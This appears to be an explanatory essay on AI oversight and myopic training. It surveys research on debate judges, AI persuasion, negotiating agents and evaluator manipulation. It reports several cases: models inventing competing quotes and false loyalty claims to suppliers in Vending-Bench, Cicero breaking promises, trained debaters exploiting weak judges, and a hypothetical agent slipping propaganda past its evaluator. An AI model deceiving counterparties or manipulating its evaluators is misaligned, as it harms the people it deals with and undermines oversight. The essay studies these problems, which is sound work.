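Debate has a weaker record when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 paper's own experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy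 from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only a little better than a coin toss. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a mistaken belief, it chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after.

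*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its tests on code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, judges did much less of their own checking once a critic had spoken.

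Weak judges may also struggle to follow an argument between two skilled opponents. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers instead work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus. This method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but did 2.8% and 3.7% worse with stronger ones. It also removes the opponent's reason to expose a flaw, so if both advisers would gain from the same false answer, the judge may hear nothing against it.

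These experiments mostly used models that were already trained, instead of training them against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that did train debaters. In Wells and others (2026), training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others (2026) found less reward hacking after debate training than after ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate can thus reduce the incentive to mislead the judge without removing it.

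### AI assistants for the evaluator

An evaluator may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An AI assistant that criticizes each answer would narrow the gap with less work than a debate, provided it can recognize the flaws and the evaluator still checks its criticisms.

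Discussion with assistants has been less useful. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then discuss it with two AI models, one on each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, which could easily be chance. Deliberation raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels included different models, but slightly lowered it when the models were identical. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. People did best when they voted separately and confident votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

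Christiano's chain of overseers, in which each agent oversees a slightly smarter one, is a more ambitious kind of assistance. Engels and colleagues calculated that in some favorable cases, such a chain would raise the chance of successful oversight from about 5% to about 95%. But when the deceiver has the advantage even over an overseer of equal general ability, a single step works best, because extra steps only add chances to fail.

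The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on tools that would analyze the algorithms inside a model during training. One optional part of its plan, which ARC describes as a goal, would determine whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". If this worked, the evaluator could detect some flaws that no argument had revealed.

### What makes AI persuasive

The other half of the model is how much persuasion can add to a score. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

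| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.6 points | Rose when later training was the same |
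| Personal information about the user | +0.4 points | Not reported |

The third change closely resembles myopic training. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would shift the person's opinion most. This raised a small Llama model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The open models' claims became less accurate, even though nobody had asked for false ones.

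False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate. An agent that invents claims can keep adding them after an honest agent might have run out of true things to say in its favor.

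### AI against expert persuaders

In two studies reported in 2026, AI was more persuasive than humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which AI changed people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, while other people changed them by 9. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinions by 0.203 scale points and a human advocate moved them by 0.135, but the chatbots held a conversation while the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute.

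Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison. Their human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place.

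The AI's lead over the human debaters disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. An approval-trained agent would maximize something close to these ratings, so making more claims would probably raise its score as well as its influence.

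People's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were. These people were discussing politics and nobody had asked them to check facts, so a careful evaluator should do better. But if she rates a conversation by how convincing and informative it felt, she is unlikely to penalize false claims.

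Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decline matters for elections, but it gives little protection against a myopic agent, because that agent receives its score at the end of the conversation.

An evaluator can reduce the agent's advantage by limiting how much it may write. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words in their debate experiments. A cap gives the evaluator fewer claims to check, and an agent with a strong honest case can use its limited words on the best evidence. However, a cap does not help the evaluator judge a claim that she has no way to verify.

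## Lying to counterparties in negotiation and games

When an agent sells a used bicycle for its owner, the owner scores the sale. The buyer is the agent's counterparty, the other side in a negotiation, sale or game, and she gives no score. If the agent falsely tells her that another customer has offered €300, she may pay €50 more. The score the owner gives then rises by exactly what the owner has gained.

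An agent that lies to a counterparty can gain from the lie even when its score is accurate, whereas an agent that misleads its evaluator needs the score to be wrong. The agent's owner can check the negotiated price on a bank statement, and lying still raises the score, because the person deceived is the counterparty, whose interests the score leaves out. Evaluating profits more carefully would not remove the incentive to lie.

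### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or bind him to anything, and the listener can't verify it. A negotiator who says "I have another offer" is using cheap talk unless he shows the signed offer. He can lie freely, but a listener who knows this can ignore him, so his words are informative only if his interests give her a reason to believe them.

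In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information one person can credibly share with another when their interests differ. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a car needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely. The car's owner wants to pay for exactly that much, and the mechanic would like to do 0.1 more. If she believed his exact reports, he would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and eventually she could no longer learn the exact amount from his reports.

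A vaguer report can survive. The mechanic says "minor" when the car needs less than 0.3 and "major" when it needs more, and she orders the average amount for each, 0.15 or 0.65. When the car needs exactly 0.3, he would like to do 0.4, which is halfway between her two orders, so he has no reason to mislabel a car on either side of the line. In general, if he wants b more work than she does, the number N of different reports that can carry meaning must satisfy

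2N(N − 1)b < 1.

"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives an example in which a sender learns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The sender wants an action that is higher than the receiver's ideal by an amount b. When b is 0.01, the sender's messages can distinguish at most seven ranges of the number. When b is 0.1, they can distinguish only two, and once b reaches 0.25, they tell the receiver nothing. The conflict is greater when two sides haggle over a price, since every euro one side gains, the other loses.

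This result assumes that both sides have worked out each other's incentives. An agent in training often talks to a partner that has not, such as a model that imitates honest people, so it can profit from lies that an experienced buyer would ignore.

### What a one-dialogue score removes

People who trade repeatedly have another reason to be honest. Suppose an honest agent earns 5 points per deal. A lie earns 8 points once, after which the customer is wary and each later deal brings only 3. With discount factor γ, honesty is worth 5 / (1 − γ) and lying is worth 8 + 3γ / (1 − γ), so lying pays when

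γ < 0.6.

Honesty is worth 50 points and lying 35 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0 honesty is worth 5 and lying 8. A myopic agent therefore always lies in this example, because it gives no weight to the points it will lose later when the customer stops trusting it.

Reputation protects only customers who find out. Suppose the agent can go on earning 8 points per lie until it is discovered, and each lie has a chance d of discovery. The condition becomes

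γ < 3 / (3 + 2d).

If customers discover one lie in five, an agent gains by lying whenever γ is below about 0.88, so even fairly patient agents lie. Scoring a whole year of deals as one episode would count some of these later losses, but it would also reward long-term plans again.

### Agents trained on the outcome

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. A copy then practised against this model, which stayed fixed, and training reinforced what the copy said in dialogues that earned it many points. The best agent also planned ahead by drafting ten candidate messages, simulating five continuations of each, and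 sending the message with the highest average score.

The agents learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could later concede them as a compromise, a tactic nobody had designed. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It asked for everything except the ball, and when the person refused, it offered to take just the hats. The person agreed, and the agent scored the full 10 points. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a model trained to imitate them gave deceptive messages a low probability, but such messages could still earn a high reward.

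Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this but did not count them or measure how many points they gained the agent. The gains from training also depended on the opponent. Against the imitator, the best agent won by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.6, slightly below the 4.7 that the imitator averaged against people, because 43% of its negotiations with them ended without a deal. People often preferred zero points to giving in to a stubborn opponent. Such a refusal comes within the dialogue, so it can deter even a myopic agent, but training against the imitator had not prepared the agent for it.

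Researchers still use this game. In *IB-RL* (2026), the agent's instructions state that its reward comes only from its own items. They include advice on opening offers, concessions and compromise, but not on honesty.

Sales pitches differ slightly because the customer's choice produces the score, although she is choosing a product rather than judging the agent's conduct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the majority's choice. The table shows a variant in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts against the original descriptions.

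| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Typical falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

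The paper's best-known figures make the effect look larger and more clear-cut than it is. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The election results and Qwen's posts are better evidence of the effect. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so success with an audience does not always require falsehood.

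The models were instructed to stay truthful both before and after training, so the experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of instructions. Like the simulated customers, people preferred the new pitches, choosing the trained Llama's version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

### The dispute over Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at once, with nothing to enforce their promises. In 2022, Meta's agent Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points over 40 online games, while its human opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero combined a component that planned its moves with a language model that wrote messages in the style of human players.

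Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They took several steps to achieve this:

- To work out which moves a message in the training data implied, they used a model trained only on situations where players seemed to be telling the truth.
- During play, Cicero based each message on the moves it intended to make that turn.
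- A filter removed messages that contradicted those moves. In a test, it caught 65% of them.

These measures had gaps. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a sincere promise could become false before the turn ended. For later turns, its messages relied on a model of what a human player would do rather than its own plans. Another filter discarded messages that would hurt its position, for example by revealing an attack to the victim, so Cicero could leave a player unprepared without lying.

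Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) concluded from the game transcripts in *AI Deception* that Cicero was "an expert liar". Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England it would defend England there, and then told Germany they were ready to attack. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After ten minutes offline in one game, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

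*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often players broke their promises in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, using software to compare promises with moves. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people. People did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of those to Cicero. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between people.

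The two findings are compatible. The software recognized promises about particular moves but not general offers of alliance, which are central to the cases Park and colleagues describe. About half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms. A player can also break few promises overall and still break the one that decides the game. But the count does rule out that Cicero broke specific promises more often than people do.

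Part of the dispute is over what counts as deception. Park and colleagues include systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Bakhtin's team focused on whether a message matched the plan behind it. The promise to defend England could be deceptive under Park's broader definition and still pass safeguards that covered only the current turn's moves.

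Cicero is weak evidence that a reward for winning teaches an agent to lie, because reinforcement learning shaped its judgment of moves, while its language model learned by imitating people. Its messages may also have contributed little to its victories. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centers, the territories that decide the game, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

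### Lies that follow from a goal in the instructions

A model may also lie without new training because someone has given it a goal that lying serves. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on four tasks: persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity, and dividing items as in the task Lewis and colleagues had used. The listener was another model with no reason to suspect deception.

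Their main measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts, divided by the number of statements. Suppose a house has neither a garage nor a garden, and the buyer thinks each is 50% likely. The distance between her beliefs and the facts is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If two statements from the seller make her 90% sure of both, the distance rises to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the misalignment is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. On 60 dialogues, this measure matched people's ratings of deception better than four alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.79.

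The models were deceptive in about 26% of turns without being told to deceive. Further training to follow instructions had different effects in different tasks. Misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger Llama model in the house task, but fell from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller one in nutrition advice. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that such training increases deception where deception helps with the task. The house task supports this, but in the task of dividing items, the smaller Llama's misalignment fell from 0.33 to 0.16 and the larger one's stayed at 0.31.

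Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives models a more realistic job. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent running a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The agent's instructions have included doing "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. In a version called Arena, several models run competing machines.

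According to Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it was also buying from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%, and the model ordered from it only once more. Because the model had so little business with the supplier left to lose, a year-long horizon gave it almost no more reason to be honest than a single dialogue would have. Futurism reported that the model also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

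Later models varied in how much they deceived. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deception but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, the next model the company covered, again invented a competing distributor's lower quote to get a discount. An honest model can still win, however. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers. Altman was praising his own company's product, and these models differ in much more than honesty, so neither comparison shows how much honesty reduces earnings.

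In a July 2026 contest, the models also deceived each other. All of them bought drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). TechFeed counts 11 broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 waited a week to tell Kimi K3 that it had abandoned their deal, and during that week both rivals undercut Kimi. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is good for customers, so the number of broken agreements doesn't measure harm. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also describes invented supplier bids and customers who were owed refunds but had their complaints ignored.

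The models received no training during these simulations, so the results show that a goal can prompt lies, but not whether earlier training had rewarded lying in similar work. To find that out, developers would have to compare versions of a model from before and after that training under the same instructions, as El and Zou did.

### Penalizing false beliefs

A penalty within the episode can replace reputation as a deterrent to lying. In the example of repeated deals, a lie earns 3 points more than honesty. If the developer catches one lie in five, the penalty for each detected lie must exceed 15 points for honesty to score higher on average.

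A developer may find it easier to detect an agent's lies to a counterparty than its deception of its evaluator, because she needs access to the agent's records more than she needs its skill. She knows how much the agent values the hats, because that information is in its instructions. If the agent mentions a competing quote, she can search its emails for one. The counterparty can't see the instructions or the emails.

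Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as such a training signal for a small Llama model in the house task.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained for task reward and low misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
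| Trained for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, like KTO, is a training algorithm. The PPO model misled buyers 77.6% less than the instruction-tuned one, but its task reward was about a quarter lower. The training itself, rather than honesty, may have caused the loss, since the model trained only for task reward also ended up at 0.40. Because training for task reward alone failed to raise it, the experiment also can't show whether successful training on sales would have increased deception. Imitating filtered dialogues looks like the best option, since it reduced misalignment substantially without lowering task reward.

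Telling models to be truthful did not reliably make them honest. The instruction improved the score of Google's Gemma 2 from 0.48 to 0.33 (lower is better), but it did not improve that of the larger Llama, which scored 0.75 with the instruction and 0.67 without it.

The penalty has loopholes too. It compares the buyer's beliefs with those she started with, so a seller who leaves an existing mistake uncorrected incurs no penalty. It also adds up the changes across all the features of the house, so a seller could correct two trivial mistakes about the garden and the garage, lie about the roof, and still avoid a penalty overall. Weighting each feature by its importance to the buyer would make the lie about the roof count for more, but someone would have to know those weights.

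### Claims the counterparty can check

Counterparties can also protect themselves by asking for evidence. Suppose bicycles are worth €100, €200 or €300, in equal numbers, and any seller can show a mechanic's certificate of the true value. A buyer who sees no certificate might offer the average, €200, so sellers of €300 bicycles show theirs. Buyers then know that the remaining bicycles are worth €150 on average, so sellers of €200 bicycles show theirs too, and only the €100 bicycles are sold without one. Sellers of the better bicycles gain from honesty within a single deal, so this works even for agents that value only immediate reward (γ = 0).

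It works only if buyers know that certificates exist and are cheap to get. It also fails for facts that nobody can certify, such as how much the other side wants the hats. For example, a supplier can demand to see a competing quote but has no way to verify a customer's loyalty.

A warranty can offer similar protection, but only if the seller takes into account future repairs, which cost more for a bad product. Suppose a warranty adds €50 to the price of a bicycle, and expected repairs cost €10 for a good one and €80 for a bad one. A shopkeeper would offer the warranty only on good bicycles. A myopic agent scored on the day of the sale would offer it on all of them, because the repairs come after its episode has ended. The buyer of a bad bicycle would still get her repairs, but the warranty would no longer indicate quality. To make it do so again, the developer has to subtract the expected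 repair costs from the agent's score at the time of sale.

### Counting the counterparty's outcome

A developer could instead reward the agent partly for how well the other side does. Suppose an honest deal gives the agent and the customer 5 points each, while a lie gives the agent 8 and the customer 1. If the agent's reward is its own points plus w times the customer's, the honest deal earns it 5 + 5w and the lie earns it 8 + w, so honesty earns more reward when w is above 0.75.

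That is a lot to ask of an owner who wants the agent to bargain for her. At w = 1, the agent wouldn't care which side got an extra euro. The developer also has to measure the customer's outcome correctly. If the developer asks for a rating right after the sale, a customer who still believes the lie will give a good one, and the agent is again rewarded for deceiving the person who scores it.

Scoring an agent on both sides' points discourages lies that hurt the counterparty, but not deception as such. When the agent in the 2017 experiment feigned interest in the books, it finished with 10 points and the person with 6. No other division of those items had a higher total, so a combined score would have rewarded that dialogue as highly as an honest one.

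### When bluffing is part of the game

Some deception needs no remedy. Park and colleagues list two game-playing AIs as examples of learned deception. Pluribus bluffed people into folding at poker, and AlphaStar learned to send troops one way as a distraction in the video game StarCraft II while it planned to attack elsewhere. Poker players agree to a game in which everyone bluffs, and they can lose only what they chose to stake. Penalizing an agent for every false belief it caused would make it useless at poker.

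The same defence applies to most of what Cicero did, since Diplomacy players expect betrayal and the humans in these experiments lied too. It doesn't apply to Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend, because that was a lie about who was playing, and Meta had not told the people in those games that one of their opponents was an AI.

Bargaining falls somewhere in between. Few people would object to a buyer who hides how much she wants a hat, but an invented quote is a false statement of fact. El and Zou point out that the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in American consumer sales, so a seller's agent can't excuse a false product description as a bluff.

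The defence also assumes that an agent will keep its bluffing inside the game. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits can spread. Their model was trained only to give bad advice, but it also lied about bookings. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models, but Andon Labs published very different results five days later. The results may differ because the model treated the vending business as a game. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. Developers could test this by giving an agent the same negotiation twice, once as a game with agreed bluffing and once as a real purchase, and comparing how often it makes false statements.

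## Whether predicting consequences exposes the evaluator to manipulation

The evaluator of a myopic agent has to predict the lasting effects of the agent's work, such as the repairs a bicycle it sells will later need. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that making these predictions can expose the evaluator to the manipulation that short episodes are supposed to prevent.

### The burden of prediction

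In ordinary reinforcement learning, the evaluator only has to recognize a good outcome, and training identifies which actions led to it. With a myopic agent, the evaluator has to work out for herself which actions will lead to a good outcome.

Ngo's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Training a myopic version would require someone to understand the advantages of each move, and Ngo thinks this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic training for future systems but accept that it has this drawback. They write that their method, MONA, would have been very unlikely to produce AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee, which top players at first thought was a blunder.

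Ngo concedes that the burden is lighter for an agent that only proposes high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. Every training method needs some prediction for plans that take decades, because nobody can wait for the results.

### Converting approval into reward

Ngo also argued that myopic training does not by itself prevent dangerous long-term behavior. Let M(s, a) be the evaluator's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Anyone can convert these approval scores into rewards for an ordinary, long-horizon agent:

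R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

The formula subtracts the discounted approval for the best action available next from the approval for the current action. The difference is the current action's immediate contribution, without the value of what it makes possible later.

The crop in the first discounting example has two states, unripe and ripe. Suppose γ is 0.9 and that selling the crop or letting it rot ends the episode.

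| State | Action | Approval M | Best approval next | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unripe | Sell | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unripe | Tend | 12 | 10 | 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3 |
| Ripe | Sell | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ripe | Let it rot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A myopic agent trained on approval tends the unripe crop because tending gets an approval of 12 rather than 5. A long-horizon agent trained on the rewards also tends it, because the reward of 3 now and the discounted reward later total 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

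The formula works for any approval scores. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this while studying why small changes in reward can change a model's behavior. An action's optimal value is the total discounted reward it leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards. These values must satisfy an equation that has exactly one solution, and the formula chooses the reward R so that the approval scores M are that solution. *From r to Q∗* (2024) proves a related one-to-one match for language models that write a text step by step.

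Ngo concluded that if planning helps an agent earn the long-horizon reward, it also helps an agent earn the matching approval. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, but asked why anyone would do it. An agent trained on approval learns immediately that tending is better, while one trained on the converted reward has to rediscover this from the later sale. Ngo accepted that the conversion alone makes training harder. He saw an advantage only if the evaluator could use later rewards to correct her earlier ratings.

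We can also infer little about danger from the equivalence. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it holds even if someone assigns every action a random number. Some long-horizon reward would match those numbers, but an agent that followed them would not start seeking power.

Ngo's equivalence assumes that the agent cannot influence the training setup. Suppose an agent could break into the training program and add 100 points to all its later scores. An ordinary agent would have a strong reason to do so, while a myopic one would gain nothing. Ngo doubted that an agent would break in by accident, so he thought the intention to tamper was the real problem.

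An agent can stumble on manipulating a person much more easily, since a little flattery may earn a little more approval. If the evaluator always adds 0.2 for flattery, that bonus is part of M, and the formula carries it over into R. Both agents then learn to flatter. But if flattery gradually makes the evaluator more generous, M changes, and the equivalence no longer applies. Ngo therefore needed a separate argument about manipulation.

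### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Suppose developers want an agent to write bestsellers but fear that a whole book could manipulate its evaluator. They have it submit one paragraph at a time and score each paragraph separately, on the assumption that no single paragraph can manipulate her. Ngo describes how this could fail:

1. The agent plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favor of AI.
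2. It submits the first paragraph.
3. To judge how well this paragraph serves the book, the evaluator predicts the remaining paragraphs, including the propaganda.
4. The propaganda she has imagined sways her, and she rates the first paragraph slightly higher.
5. Training reinforces the kind of planning that produced it.

Suppose the opening of an honest novel deserves a rating of 0.6 and the opening of the propaganda novel deserves 0.5. If imagining the rest of the propaganda novel adds 0.2 to her rating, its opening gets 0.7 and outscores the honest one. Setting γ to 0 does not prevent this, because the agent receives the extra 0.2 for the first paragraph itself.

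Even if the evaluator could predict that the book will contain propaganda without imagining the text, Ngo argues that she would not know whether the propaganda helps make the book a bestseller. To find out, she would have to analyze it closely enough to understand its effects on readers. He also assumes that she can't tell in advance what will manipulate her, since if she could, she would not need short episodes for protection.

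The example depends on what the evaluator knows about the agent's plan. An honest novel and a propaganda novel could open with the same paragraph, and if she saw only that paragraph, she would have to score both the same. Ngo counts the agent's thoughts as part of its action, so she may see the plan as well. Reading the agent's reasoning can help her catch planned manipulation, but it can also give her the persuasive material she then imagines in detail.

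The evaluator in Ngo's example could avoid the propaganda by asking how she herself would finish the book. This is the safest of several ways to construct approval that Farquhar and colleagues list. The propaganda would not help her own version, so the agent would get no approval for it. But the agent would also get no credit for an opening that only it could finish well. Farquhar and colleagues expect evaluators will often do better to assume the agent will carry on, as she does in the example.

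She could also pay forecasters to predict the book's sales and tell her only the number. That would keep the propaganda away from her, but it would not remove the reward for writing it. If propaganda sells, honest forecasters will predict high sales, and she will approve the opening without knowing why the forecast is high. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same weakness in a prediction market, whose traders may foresee a high reward without mentioning that the agent will earn it by cheating.

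### How detailed the prediction has to be

A less detailed forecast might protect the evaluator. If she pictures only an outline of the propaganda novel, the outline might add just 0.05 to her rating, and the honest opening would win 0.60 to 0.55. Ngo replies that she then cannot reward any plan whose quality depends on details missing from the outline, so a forecast too coarse to reproduce the manipulation is also too coarse to train a highly capable agent.

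Ngo thinks it is possible but unlikely that a forecast would be good enough for building rockets and too rough for manipulation. Such a forecast could exist if manipulation needed more precision than ordinary work. For example, propaganda may fail if a few words are wrong, while a sound plan may still look sound in a rough forecast. But Ngo thinks engineering is generally more sensitive to small errors than persuasion is. In his example, an agent building a rocket in simulation makes particular nuts and bolts months before the rocket is finished, and the evaluator can approve of them only if she can predict that the rocket will need exactly those.

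The rocket example shows that training a capable agent can require very detailed predictions, but not that those details would manipulate anyone. An engineer can work out the load on every bolt with only a vague idea of what the agent will say, so her forecast need not include anything persuasive. She might still approve a flawed design, but because she didn't know enough to detect the flaw, not because imagined propaganda swayed her. Ngo's dilemma is therefore much stronger for novels, speeches and advice, where the evaluator has to judge the same words that might sway her.

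### Errors in approval and in reward

Shah accepted that myopic training might not produce an agent that thinks only in the short term. He defended the training by arguing that small errors in a reward can favor catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

Xu shows that if every reward is wrong by at most ε, the optimal value of an action can be wrong by as much as ε / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a mistaken bonus of 0.1 at every step can be worth 10 points, so an agent may give up almost 10 points of real value to reach a situation where it can keep collecting the bonus. With γ at 0, the same bonus adds only 0.1 to the value of an action. Small approval errors can still add up to a large loss over many steps, but the agent has no reason to steer toward situations where it can keep collecting the bonus.

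Ngo answered that the relevant error is the one in the process that produces the approval. Suppose the evaluator calculates her approval by adding up the value of the next hundred steps, and she overestimates each by 0.1. Her approval is then 10 points too high, the same error the long-horizon agent makes.

Shah doubted that people judge actions this way. In his experience, they mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is new. Most people reject killing one person to save five with his organs, and Shah didn't think they do so by comparing outcomes. He also mentioned a well-known experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. He granted that a person giving rewards would probably have stopped it too, but thought that people are better at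 giving approval than at giving rewards.

Ngo found this plausible for tasks where people already know what the agent should do. An agent that invents new strategies will take actions that no rule of thumb covers, so he expected the evaluator to fall back on predicting outcomes. If she approves whatever she expects to bring in more berries, for example, a berry-picking agent learns to acquire power that helps it pick berries. Shah replied that the evaluator would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought a watchful person could penalize the same behavior with ordinary rewards.

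An evaluator's habits of judgment can protect against manipulation or make it easier. An evaluator who marks down propaganda on principle does not need to predict its effect on sales. But raters also habitually favor confident prose and agreement with their own views, and models have learned to exploit both in training.

### An evaluator stronger than the agent

Ngo asked how anyone could supervise an agent to a superhuman level in a game like Go without assigning values to outcomes. Shah pointed to debate and iterated amplification, in which a person judges with the help of AI systems. In a debate, the judge and one debater oversee the other debater. Together they can be stronger than the agent they train, even if that agent is better than any unaided human. Developers would still want the agent because it works much faster than its overseers.

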